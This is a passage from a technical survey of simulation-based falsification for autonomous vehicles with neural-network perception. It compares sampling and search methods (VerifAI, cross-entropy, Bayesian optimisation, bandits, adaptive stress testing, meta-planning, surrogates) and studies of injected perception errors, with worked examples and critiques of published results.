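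| Start | Does AlexNet miss the car? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | yes, car in the middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | yes, car in the middle | −23.86 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | yes, car in the middle | −24.38 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | yes | +7.40 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | yes | +7.67 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | yes | +9.93 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | no, car moved to the right | +9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | no, car moved to the left | +12.41 |

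The two runs from 27 mph and 45 metres are the best evidence in the study that the miss caused the crash. The vehicle model tracks only distance along the road, so moving the other car sideways in the picture changes only the classifier's output. That move turned a collision into a stop with about 9 metres to spare.

Three of the misses did not lead to a crash. If those starts lie inside the region of uncertainty, where a classifier that is wrong in every frame causes a crash, then AlexNet must have recognised the car in a later frame. If they lie outside it, the radar was enough to prevent a crash.

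Inception-v3's miss at 4.88 metres does not affect the outcome, because the simulated car crashes from that distance at any speed from 4 to 40 mph, even if the classifier is correct.

The scores fall into two groups, one between +7 and +13 and one around −24, with nothing in between. At 45 metres, an extra 2 mph is enough to move the score from one group to the other. This may be because the controller switches between modes. A search that moves toward lower scores would get little warning of such a drop. A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) can stop within the radar's 30 metres by braking at about 2.1 m/s², roughly a quarter of the 8 m/s² that the braking car in the first example can manage. A crash under these conditions therefore depends on this particular controller and vehicle model as well as on the misclassified picture, so a real car with the same classifier would not necessarily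 crash.

### A cow detector with 95% accuracy

For the second study, Dreossi and colleagues adapted Udacity's driving simulator. The car follows fixed waypoints and brakes when a small network reports a cow on the road. They trained the network on 800 simulated road images, and it classified 95% of another 200 correctly. The three parameters were the cow's sideways position (up to 4 metres either way), its rotation, and the strength of the red colour channel. Halton and grid sampling found a cluster of misses in one corner of this parameter space and an isolated miss elsewhere.

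This time the researchers skipped the simulations with a perfect network and an always-wrong one, and went straight from the pictures in which the network missed the cow to full simulation runs. The car hit the cow in most of these runs, though the study gives no exact count.

A network with 95% accuracy can fail like this because its mistakes within a single run are probably correlated. The frames all show the same cow, at the same angle and in the same colours, so if the network misses it once, it may well miss it again and again. If the mistakes were independent from frame to frame, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in ten trillion. Accuracy measured on separate images doesn't show how long the misses last.

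Retraining on the missed pictures helped only a little. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), a follow-up by Dreossi, Somesh Jha and Seshia, describes two retrained versions of the network with about 92% accuracy. With both, the car still hit the cow, but at a lower speed because the network detected it earlier. The paper also reports results for a training rule that tolerates mistakes made with low confidence. The best setting raised accuracy on the missed pictures to 89% but lowered it to 50% on the original test images, which is chance level if half of them show a cow. The 89% doesn't mean much, because the average log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, was about 0.69 on both sets, the same as a network would score by giving "cow" and "not cow" equal odds for every picture.

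### Is always-wrong perception the worst case?

When the method removes U⁻ in step 3, it assumes that a car that is safe with a network that is always wrong is also safe with one that is sometimes wrong. This is true for simple emergency braking because a detection can only add braking. However right and wrong answers alternate, the car reaches radar range no faster than it would with no detections. The assumption may not hold for other controllers.

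Suppose a car is four time steps away from a cyclist in the middle of a wide road. At each step the network outputs "cyclist" or "vehicle", and the controller moves the car 1 metre to the left for a cyclist and 1 metre to the right for a vehicle. To get past, the car must be more than 1.5 metres to one side, so the score is its final sideways distance minus 1.5.

| Correct answers out of 4 | Final position | Score |
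|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 m to the left | +2.5 |
| 3 | 2 m to the left | +0.5 |
| 2 | straight ahead | −1.5 |
| 1 | 2 m to the right | +0.5 |
| 0 | 4 m to the right | +2.5 |

The car passes on the left with perfect perception and on the right with always-wrong perception, so this start belongs to both U⁺ and U⁻, and step 3 removes it from the search. Yet of the sixteen possible sequences of answers, the six with two correct and two wrong all end in a collision. The search is meant to reveal that the controller needs to commit to one side, even though a sensible engineer would design it that way.

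Control theory has a general version of this problem. A switched system switches between fixed rules of motion, and San Martín (2009), in *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems*, notes that it can become unstable even if each rule is stable on its own. For example, let the state be two error values (a, b) that should both go to zero. Rule A turns (a, b) into (2b, 0), and rule B turns it into (0, 2a). Applying either rule twice gives (0, 0). But starting from (1, 0) and alternating B and A gives (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8), (16, 0) and so on without limit. If A describes the loop when perception is right and B the loop when it is wrong, the errors would go to zero in both of the simulations that the method runs. San Martín adds that some switching patterns can also stabilise a system that has unstable rules.

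"Always wrong" is also only well defined for a yes-or-no answer. With three labels there are two ways to be wrong at each step, and a distance estimate can be wrong by any amount in either direction. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US report, covers a fatal accident where this matters. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car's radar detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the impact. For the next five seconds the label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and when it was vehicle or bicycle, the software assumed that the object would move along the neighbouring lane. Fortune (2019)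 reports that the system never predicted that the pedestrian's path would cross the car's. Every one of these labels was wrong, but a simulation of always-wrong perception that used a constant "vehicle" or a constant "unknown object" would not reproduce what happened.

This is a moderate problem for falsification, because the method can miss failures outside the region of uncertainty, but step 5 still confirms the failures it finds inside. An engineer who doubts that always-wrong perception is the worst case can skip step 2 and search all of U⁺, which requires more pictures.

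The problem is more serious when the goal is to prove safety. Dreossi and colleagues hope to extend the method to such proofs, given a tool that can prove properties of the two simplified models and a systematic way to cover the region of uncertainty. In the cyclist example, both simplified models are safe and the region of uncertainty is empty, so the proof would succeed even though the car could still hit the cyclist. Ruling this out would require either showing for each controller that an extra correct answer from the perception network never makes the outcome worse, or replacing always-wrong perception with a more pessimistic model.

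In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu had already objected that, although the method is very useful for debugging, it is unclear how it could guarantee safety. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues kept the simulation with perfect perception as a first check for faults in the controller itself. They then replaced always-wrong perception with a model in which the network may give any answer at any step. In the cyclist example, this model includes all sixteen sequences and so exposes the six collisions.

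Their own example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. Its position and heading are each divided into three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is far to one side and heading further out, three of the nine estimates keep it safe because they make the controller turn back, even though two of them are wrong. The analysis identifies such harmless errors in advance, instead of finding them one simulation at a time. It works because the model is small and has discrete steps. For systems that mix continuous motion with switching modes, such as the braking controller, Seshia and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach a given state, even if the motion is linear. They therefore expect autonomous driving to need safety checks during operation as well as before it.

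### What later tools kept

Later testing tools have mostly dropped the split and simulate the complete system. VERIFAI, by Dreossi and colleagues, keeps the abstract feature space, Halton sampling and the requirement on the whole vehicle, but treats the simulator as a black box and doesn't need perfect or always-wrong versions of the perception network. In one test, a car had to change lanes around traffic cones and a broken-down car, starting when its network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the moving car. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the cars collided.

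Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, contrast their approach with using static images to find candidates. Their optimiser uses a score from complete simulated runs. In one run, the network repeatedly failed to detect a white car ahead, but the vehicle steered around it. The search then kept the colours and car models fixed and varied only the starting positions of two vehicles and the walking speed of a pedestrian, until failures to detect the white car led to a rear-end collision. Tests on single images could have revealed that the network had trouble with the white car, but not which of these two runs would end in a collision.

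Complete runs also make it possible to set time limits on perception. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, a 2019 follow-up to that work, gives the example of a requirement that the system classify a road user correctly within one second of its becoming visible to the lidar. A classifier that keeps switching between answers for five seconds would fail this requirement, even if it classified many individual frames correctly.

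Simulating the whole system requires more rendering and no longer separates the network's faults from the controller's. An engineer can still tell them apart with little extra work by repeating a failed run with perfect perception. If the car still crashes, a better network will not prevent the crash. Analysing the parts separately has lasted longer among researchers who want proofs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) sorts their methods into three groups. Some verify the network together with a model of the sensor, some surround the perception component with contracts, and some replace it with a probabilistic model of its errors.

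## Algorithms that choose the next condition to simulate

Once the vehicle, its network and the scenery run together in one simulator, the search algorithm only has to choose which condition to try before each run. Poor choices waste time because simulation is slow. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that a run in CARLA can take a minute or more, so a thousand such runs in sequence take most of a day.

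### The VerifAI cycle

VerifAI, the toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, organises the search as a cycle of four steps:

1. The sampler picks a point in the abstract feature space, such as 16:40, 12% cloud and an obstacle 31 metres ahead.
2. VerifAI sends the point to the simulator, which runs the closed loop and sends back the vehicle's path.
3. The monitor turns the path into a score. This can be the robustness score of a formula or any function the user writes.
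4. VerifAI files the point in a results table and gives the score to the sampler. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, violations go into an error table and all other points into a safe table.

Random and Halton samplers ignore the score in step 4. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* calls these samplers passive, and lists three active ones that use the score: cross-entropy, Bayesian optimisation and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing tries a point near the current one and moves there if the score is lower. If the score is higher by d, it still moves with probability exp(−βd), which lets it leave a local minimum that contains no failure. Elimelech and colleagues instead call cross-entropy passive, because it doesn't build a model of how the score depends on the conditions.

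The traffic-cone experiment, in which the network failed to detect cones with an orange car behind them, used this cycle with active samplers. The formula required the moving car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes. Dreossi and colleagues report that samplers guided by the formula's score found violations efficiently, but they don't give the number of runs or compare the samplers with random sampling. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find such failures, but much weaker evidence that guiding the search with the score helped.

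The result also depends on the range of colours searched. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* sets up a version of this example in which the broken-down car's red, green and blue values range over 0.5–1, 0.25–0.75 and 0–0.5. That range contains orange, brown and mustard, but no white, black or blue. If the original experiment used the same range, it started with colours close to that of a traffic cone and couldn't have tested whether a white car causes the same trouble.

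### Cross-entropy sampling

Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch of conditions from a probability distribution, keeps the ones with the lowest scores (the elite), and fits the distribution to them before drawing the next batch. Corso and colleagues give the general rule for the new settings θ of the distribution:

θ_new = the θ that maximises Σ [score of xᵢ < ε] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) · log q(xᵢ; θ)

The sum runs over the batch. The square bracket is 1 for a run in the elite and 0 otherwise, p is the original distribution over conditions, and q is the distribution that produced the batch. Ideally ε would be zero, so that only failures count, but an early batch may contain no failures, so the method sets ε so that a fixed share of the batch, often between 1% and 20%, falls below it. The weight p/q corrects for conditions that q draws more often than p. It is needed to estimate the failure rate, but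 can be left out if the search is only meant to find failures.

VerifAI's version divides the range of each parameter into equal bins. Fitting sets the new probability of each bin to the share of elite runs that fall in it. A bin with no elite runs would get probability zero and never be sampled again, so the new share is commonly averaged with the old probability.

Here are two rounds for the braking car, with the hours from 6 to 18 split into three bins. Each round has 12 runs, divided between the bins in exact proportion to their probabilities, and the elite are the three runs with the lowest scores. The scores are invented.

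| | Morning (6–10) | Midday (10–14) | Evening (14–18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scores | +12, +9, +3, +10 | +15, +14, +15, +13 | +8, +2, +11, +1 |
| Share of the elite | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Probability, round 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Scores | +7, +11, +5, +12 | +14, +15 | +6, +1, −2, +9, +3, +10 |
| Share of the elite | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability, round 3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

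For the evening in the second round, the calculation is (1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1/2. A run in the second round produces a counterexample with a score of −2. In the third round, nine of the twelve runs are in the evening, compared with four in the first.

With one parameter, evening runs become 2.25 times as common, so the search finds evening failures about 2.25 times as often. If a failure requires particular values of six parameters, and the search favors each of those values by the same factor, it finds that failure about 130 times as often (2.25 to the power 6).

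Separate bins for each parameter cannot represent combinations of parameters. Suppose the network fails when the car drives towards a low sun, either east in the morning or west in the evening. The elite then contains as many morning runs as evening runs, and as many eastbound runs as westbound. The sampler learns to avoid midday and driving north or south, but half of its proposals still have the sun behind the car. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest future work on how the parameters vary together.

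Replacing the bins with a bell curve makes it possible to represent some combinations of parameter values. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) sets the curve's centre to the mean of the elite runs and its spread to their covariance, which includes how the parameters vary together. A single curve has a different problem when failures occur in two separate regions. If the elite runs are at 7:00 and 17:00, the next batch centres on their mean, noon, which is the safest time of day.

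### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses every previous run to predict the scores of untested conditions, whereas cross-entropy sampling keeps only a distribution. The prediction usually comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the scores of similar conditions as correlated. For each untested condition, the model gives an expected score and an uncertainty. The search alternates between updating the model with the latest run and simulating the condition that looks most promising.

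With a single run so far, the update is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that before any runs the model expects a score of m with standard deviation s everywhere, and that the first run scores y. For a condition whose score has correlation r with that of the first run:

expected score = m + r(y − m)

uncertainty = s√(1 − r²)

One common rule picks the condition with the smallest value of "expected score minus two uncertainties", a cautious guess at how low the score could be. Let m = +10 and s = 6, and let the first run, at 16:00, score +2:

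| Candidate | Correlation with 16:00 | Expected score | Uncertainty | Expected − 2 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | 0.99 | +2.1 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 17:00 | 0.80 | +3.6 | 3.6 | −3.6 |
| 9:00 | 0 | +10 | 6 | −2.0 |

The algorithm next simulates 17:00 rather than 16:10, which has the lowest expected score, because a run at 16:10 would add almost no information. Comparing thousands of candidates this way requires no rendering, so the method is useful when each run is slow.

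The predictions are only as accurate as the assumed correlations. In the emergency braking study, an extra 2 mph lowered the score from about +8 to −24. A smooth curve would predict about −8 halfway between, but no run scored near that. Corso and colleagues add that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and many runs. However, the model can allow for random variation in the scores, which is useful if repeated runs under the same conditions give different scores.

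### Bandit sampling and the 2021 study

A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide the money between the best machine so far and machines that have had few tries. Viswanadha and colleagues treat the bins of each parameter as the machines. For each parameter, the sampler picks the bin j with the largest

Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j)

where μ_j is the share of runs in the bin that produced a counterexample, T_j is the number of runs in it so far, and t counts all runs. (The paper's prose has the sampler minimise Q, but its algorithm takes the largest value, which is what the formula requires.) The second term is a bonus for neglected bins.

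After the 24 runs in the cross-entropy example, the morning has had 8 runs, midday 6 and the evening 10, including one failure in the evening. For run 25, Q is 0.90 for the morning, 1.04 for midday and 0.1 + 0.80 = 0.90 for the evening. The bandit sampler therefore chooses midday, which cross-entropy sampling now rarely selects. The bonuses shrink as the counts grow, so the failures have more influence on later choices. The rule ignores near misses, since a run that scores +1 and one that scores +15 both count as "no failure". Until the first counterexample, it therefore only spreads its runs over the bins.

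The 2021 study compared the samplers on seven driving scenarios based on pre-crash situations described by the US road safety agency. Each sampler had 30 minutes per scenario in CARLA, and each run could last at most about 30 simulated seconds. A run counted as a counterexample if the car's centre came within 5 metres of another vehicle's centre. Cross-entropy found slightly more counterexamples than the bandit sampler, and both found more than Halton sampling. Viswanadha and colleagues judged the bandit sampler's points to be more varied, but they based this on plots and gave no measure of variety.

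They also ran five simulators in parallel, which completed 2.73 to 5.04 times as many runs, depending on the scenario. Five simulators alone cannot do more than five times the work, so the highest figure is probably partly due to runs that happened to end early. For Halton sampling, the extra runs narrowed the confidence interval for the failure rate to between 0.44 and 0.61 of its former width. This is about the expected narrowing, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

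In another part of the study, the sampler searched for runs that break several requirements at once. The car approached an intersection along with five other vehicles, and each requirement was to stay at least 5 metres away from one of them. The user ranks the requirements in a "rulebook", a graph with arrows from more important requirements to less important ones. One run counts as a worse violation than another if, for every requirement on which it scores higher, it scores lower on a more important one. The sampler keeps the worst violations found so far and favours the bins that produced them.

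| Setup | Violated, one simulator | Violated, five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked requirements | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Unranked requirements | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

When the researchers combined the five requirements into one formula, violated only if all five are, cross-entropy found no counterexamples. This search is hard because the formula joins the requirements with "or", so its score is the largest of the five. Bringing the car close to four vehicles doesn't lower the score while the fifth is far away. These are traffic scenarios, so how the samplers would compare in a search over fog and sunlight remains open.

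### Adaptive stress testing

The samplers described so far choose all the conditions before a run begins. This works poorly for rain on a lidar sensor, because drops scatter the beams differently in every scan, so the system can fail in one run but not in another at the same rain rate. Adaptive stress testing instead makes a new choice at each time step and searches for the most likely sequence of choices that ends in failure.

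Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, use it to test lidar perception in simulated rain. Their search earns a reward at each step:

- log p(a) for a disturbance a with probability p(a), if the run continues
- 0 when the perception system fails
- −α, a large penalty, if the run ends without a failure

Less likely disturbances have more negative log-probabilities, so they reduce the reward more. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most probable failure.

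Monte Carlo tree search looks for that run by storing the disturbance sequences tried so far as a tree. It follows branches with high rewards, adds a new disturbance at the end, and completes the run with random disturbances. It then uses the run's total reward to update every branch it followed. Each disturbance is a random seed that determines which points the simulated rain removes, shifts or adds. The search can therefore work with any weather model that accepts a seed and returns the probability of its output.

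In a small demonstration, the only disturbance was that each lidar point on one turning car could be removed, with probability 0.1. Removing a point makes the run nine times less likely than keeping it, so the most likely failure is the one that removes the fewest points. The search found that deleting 15 points in a single scan changed the car's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees. The ISO attack, which deletes the points that matter most to the detector in each scan, removed 112 points.

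The main experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, with artificial rain. A failure meant losing track of a vehicle, misplacing it by more than 2 metres, or mispredicting its path by more than 15 metres. Tree search and random search each had up to 2,000 attempts per scene:

| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, tree search | Random search |
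|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm/h, any failure | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5–15 mm/h, any failure | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5–15 mm/h, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

ISO reached 69.1% in the "any failure" comparison, but it did so by deleting a far larger share of the points on the vehicles, and Delecki and colleagues consider such deletion unlikely in real weather. The tree search took an average of 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60, so the extra time may account for part of the tree search's lead in lighter rain, where that lead was smaller. At 90 minutes each, the 123 scenes take more than a week on one desktop computer.

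None of these failures is a counterexample in the sense used so far, because the drives are recordings and the car cannot react. In one scene, rain makes a neighbouring vehicle driving straight ahead appear to be turning into the car's lane. This might make a real car brake hard for no reason, but the experiment has no controller to apply the brakes. The result is also a rain rate together with a particular pattern of drops, which nobody can reproduce on a test track.

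### Meta-planning

Elimelech and colleagues' meta-planning method also grows a tree, but each node is a whole environment and the run it produced. The method picks a node, replaces some of its obstacles, and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects. 80% of the time, the best-performing variant picks the node whose run came closest to a collision. Otherwise, it draws a random environment and picks the node most similar to it, so that the search doesn't keep varying a single near miss.

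The test used the lidar car described earlier, with a neural-network controller, and the search had to place three obstacles on its track so that it crashed. Elimelech and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of three track lengths and counted simulated control steps as well as tests. These are the averages until the first crash:

| Method | Short track: tests | Short track: steps | Long track: tests | Long track: steps |
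|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, best variant | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, meta-planning needed 35% as many steps as random placement. Most of the reduction came from needing fewer than half as many tests. The rest came from restarting runs part-way, which cut the average test from 91 steps to 68. On the short track, meta-planning did only slightly better than Bayesian optimisation.

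The comparison leaves out cross-entropy sampling, and the Bayesian optimiser ran with the default settings of a standard software package. Elimelech and colleagues stress that no method is best in every case. A bigger concern for perception is that partial runs may save less time with a camera. The general version of the method re-creates the sensor data along the old path and compares it with the original to find when the sensor first detects a change. With a camera, this requires rendering images, which is often the slowest part of a run. A geometric check can replace the rendering, and it worked well here because the lidar had a short range, but an obstacle may be in a camera's view from the start of the run. The study also varied only obstacles, not weather.

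### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a model that predicts the result of a simulation run with less computation than the run itself. The Gaussian process in Bayesian optimisation is one example. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, a tool that can use a decision tree or a neural network as its surrogate instead.

The decision-tree version of FlexiFal trains a tree on random runs to predict their scores from yes-or-no questions about the inputs. It then takes the conditions along the branch with the lowest predicted score, which for the braking car might be "hour above 16.2 and cloud below 20%". FlexiFal simulates random points that meet those conditions and, if it finds too few violations, retrains the tree with the new runs. The neural-network version trains a network to imitate the physical system itself, so that existing tools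 for attacking neural networks can search for inputs that lead to an unsafe output. FlexiFal replays those inputs in the real simulator, because the imitation may be wrong.

The decision tree found violations in 33 of 37 benchmark problems. The neural network found them in 14, partly because the network version supports only some types of requirements. On a problem with an F-16 aircraft, the tree needed 400 simulations to find one counterexample and only 500 to find 50. But the tree often needed more simulations than other tools. On one problem with a line of cars, it took about 170 on average, while another tool took 3.

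The benchmarks are systems such as an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, water tanks and a bouncing ball, and the variables are starting states and simple input signals. None of the systems has a camera, a lidar sensor or any other perception. The method could be applied to systems with perception, since it needs only inputs and scores, but a hundred extra runs take far more computation for a rendered street than for a bouncing ball.

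*Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026) uses surrogates to skip some simulator runs. The surrogate predicts each test's score with a margin of error, and the simulator runs only if the resulting range contains both passing and failing scores. A prediction of +9 ± 4 counts as a pass without a run, while +3 ± 4 requires one. This method can miss a failure where the score drops suddenly, as in the braking study, unless the margin is wide enough at that point.

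### Comparing the methods

These studies used different systems and different measures of success, so no single ranking covers them all. Their designs still suggest where each is likely to do well:

| Method | Simulation cost | Mixed number and category parameters | Flat or jumping scores | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random or Halton | High if failures are rare, but easy to run in parallel | Easy | No effect on the choice of runs | Large failure regions come up most |
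| Cross-entropy | A batch of runs per round | Easy with bins, awkward with a bell curve | Flat scores make the elite arbitrary | Low, tends towards one region |
| Bayesian optimisation | Few runs, with some calculation between them | Awkward without adaptation | Weak on both | Low unless restarted |
| Bandit | Close to cross-entropy in the 2021 study | Easy with bins | Uses only failures, so jumps do no harm | Higher, by design |
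| Adaptive stress testing | Up to 2,000 attempts per scene | Depends only on the weather model | Little guidance before the first failure | Low, aims for the most likely one |
| Meta-planning | Few runs, often partial | Handles objects of any type and number | Tolerates jumps, and explores when scores are flat | Not measured |
| Decision tree | Some hundreds of runs | Easy once categories have a suitable code | Good with jumps, poor with flat scores | Many failures, often from one region |

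The column on mixed parameters partly contradicts Elimelech and colleagues, who write that cross-entropy and Bayesian methods do not naturally support discrete inputs. Their claim is fair for a bell curve or a standard Gaussian process, because neither has an obvious distance between "fog" and "rain". But a method that uses bins can give each category its own bin. VerifAI sets up a cross-entropy sampler for the cone example, which has ten continuous parameters and three categorical ones with five options each.

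Tests of perception often produce flat scores. If the network detects the obstacle at full range in every kind of cloud, all these runs get the same score, which gives an active sampler no basis for choosing the next condition. A more informative monitor can help, for example by recording how late the network detected the obstacle, even in runs where the car stopped in plenty of time.

### One failure, many kinds of failure, or a failure rate

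An engineer debugging an early version wants to find any one failure quickly. Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy sampling suit this purpose because both favour conditions close to those that looked dangerous in earlier simulations.

Before retraining a network, an engineer would want failures of many kinds, so concentrating runs around a known failure becomes a drawback. Fifty collisions in the same evening glare may be little more useful than one. A bandit sampler spreads its runs more widely. Another option is to exclude the conditions already found, for instance with a `require` statement in the Scenic program, and search again. The engineer must also judge how many kinds of failure the search has found, because the sampler cannot determine whether failures in glare at 16:30 and 17:10 have the same cause.

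For a failure rate, the way the search chose its runs has to enter the calculation. In round 2 of the cross-entropy example, one run in twelve failed, or 8.3%. That overstates the rate, because the sampler picked evenings half the time and the original program picks them a third of the time. The importance-sampling formula that Corso and colleagues give corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failed runs

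Here N is 12, and the single failure has weight (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so the estimate is (2/3)/12, or about 5.6%. An estimate from one failure is very rough, but with many failures this method can reach a given precision with far fewer runs than random sampling. It works only if every condition that can cause a failure keeps some chance of selection. If midday's chance had dropped to zero after the first round, the formula would have left out midday failures, however many runs followed. The usual form of Bayesian optimisation picks each condition by a fixed rule, so there is no q to divide by. The share of its runs that fail reflects how well the search worked, so it doesn't estimate how often the car would crash.

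## Deviation in the environment, in the sensor reading and in the dynamics

Most of the searches so far vary what the camera or lidar records, such as the light, the weather or the objects in the scene. A car can also crash because a sensor is faulty or because its brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed. All of these are deviations from the nominal condition, the expected setting for which the engineers designed the controller. They enter the loop equation at different places:

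x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

| What changes | The right-hand side becomes | Example | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | f(x, g(h(x, e′))) | Fog hides the obstacle until it is 22 metres away | Anything that bypasses perception, such as a slippery road |
| Sensor reading | f(x, g(h(x, e) + d)) | The reported distance is 10 metres too long | Whether any real condition would cause the error |
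| Dynamics | f′(x, g(h(x, e))) | Wet tyres reduce braking from 8 to 6 m/s² | A network that misreads the scene in front of it |

When e changes, the same camera and network process a different scene. The simulation then produces the perception error, which can grow or shrink from frame to frame as the car approaches the obstacle. This requires the tester to render the scenes.

With an error d, the tester specifies the mistake directly. The plus sign is shorthand, since d can also add or delete an object. The tester can try failures whose cause nobody has modelled, without rendering images. The always-wrong perception used in compositional falsification is an extreme case.

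A change in the dynamics f does not change the network's output for a given scene. It can still affect perception indirectly, because a car that brakes badly gets closer to the obstacle and its camera records different images.

Some faults do not fit neatly into any of the three rows. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes sensor degradation as a gradual decline that makes a sensor deviate from its "nominal or expected output". A scratched lens, for example, changes h itself, and the resulting error may depend on the scene, for instance if the scratch affects the image only when the camera faces a low sun. Actuator errors, such as a steering motor that turns the wheels too far, occur between g and f, and engineers usually model them as part of f.

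Testers of real cars have tried to separate perception from control in a similar way. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, now has a nominal "standard range" of tests and adds "robustness layers" that depart from it. Some layers, such as darkness or rain, are meant to challenge perception, while others, such as small changes in the other car's speed or heading, are meant to challenge the controller. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, measures how the layers affect one production-grade camera and one radar on a test track. As expected, darkness clearly degraded the camera and left the radar almost unaffected. But changing the other car's heading, which was supposed to test control, also made the camera detect fewer cars at 100 to 150 metres and measure the distance of nearer ones less accurately. Perez and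 colleagues conclude that perception and control cannot be fully separated in such tests. They recorded only the sensors' output, so the study does not show whether a car would have braked too late.

### Injecting errors between perception and control

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) used errors in the sensor reading to find out which perception mistakes are most dangerous. They call these mistakes hallucinations and define them by what the controller receives, regardless of their cause.

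The simulated car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights. It has to cross a one-way street on which five cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the other cars will occupy the junction, chooses the nearest gap it can reach, and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. The simulation adds ordinary sensor error to the true positions of the visible cars, and an injection module alters this information before it reaches the controller. The simulation has no camera images or neural network.

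The module can inject an error intermittently or permanently. In intermittent mode it makes a new random draw in every control cycle, while in permanent mode a single draw at the start determines whether the error is present for the whole run. Each draw has a 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% chance of producing an error. Nascimento and colleagues analysed 9,661 runs with the module on and 8,695 baseline runs with it off, which still had normal sensor error.

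| Error | What the module does | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline | Change in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removes one of the first three cars | 5.20 | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | Removes all cars in a strip 40° to 60° wide on the left | 4.92 | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Rotates the reported positions by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | −1.72 m |
| Phantom | Adds a car that does not exist | 2.23 | −1.60 m |
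| Latency | Delays the information by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Multiplies every car's distance from the junction by one random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (not significant) | −1.52 m |

With all types combined, the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without) were 3.09 times the baseline odds. The baseline odds were about 0.01, so there were three or four collisions per hundred runs instead of about one.

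The effects varied widely within each type of error, which the averages do not show. Rotating the positions by 25° to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but half that delay made no significant difference. Errors in which the module omitted the third car or reported it when it was absent lowered the odds to 0.24 times the baseline. These results depend on the direction, speed and spacing of the traffic at this one junction, as Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge, so the ranking could differ at another junction.

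The distance figures have a more serious problem. The five error probabilities in the "permanent" runs had roughly equal numbers of runs, so on average an error would have occurred in (1 + 5 + 10 + 25 + 50)/5, or about 18%, of them. The average minimum distance in these runs was 1.73 metres below the baseline of 8.62. Even if every affected run had a minimum distance of zero, the average would have dropped by only 0.18 × 8.62, or about 1.6 metres, so some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed. The reduction was also nearly the same at a probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres), which is hard to explain if the errors caused it.

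The collision figures are more believable. The odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at error probabilities of 1% and 5%, but were 8.53 times as high at 50%, as one would expect if the errors caused the crashes. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred, which would help to settle the matter.

An engineer can use such results to decide which mistakes a perception system most needs to avoid. The results do not show how often those mistakes occur, because their probability (50%, for example) is a setting of the experiment.

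### Tolerance and the nearest violation

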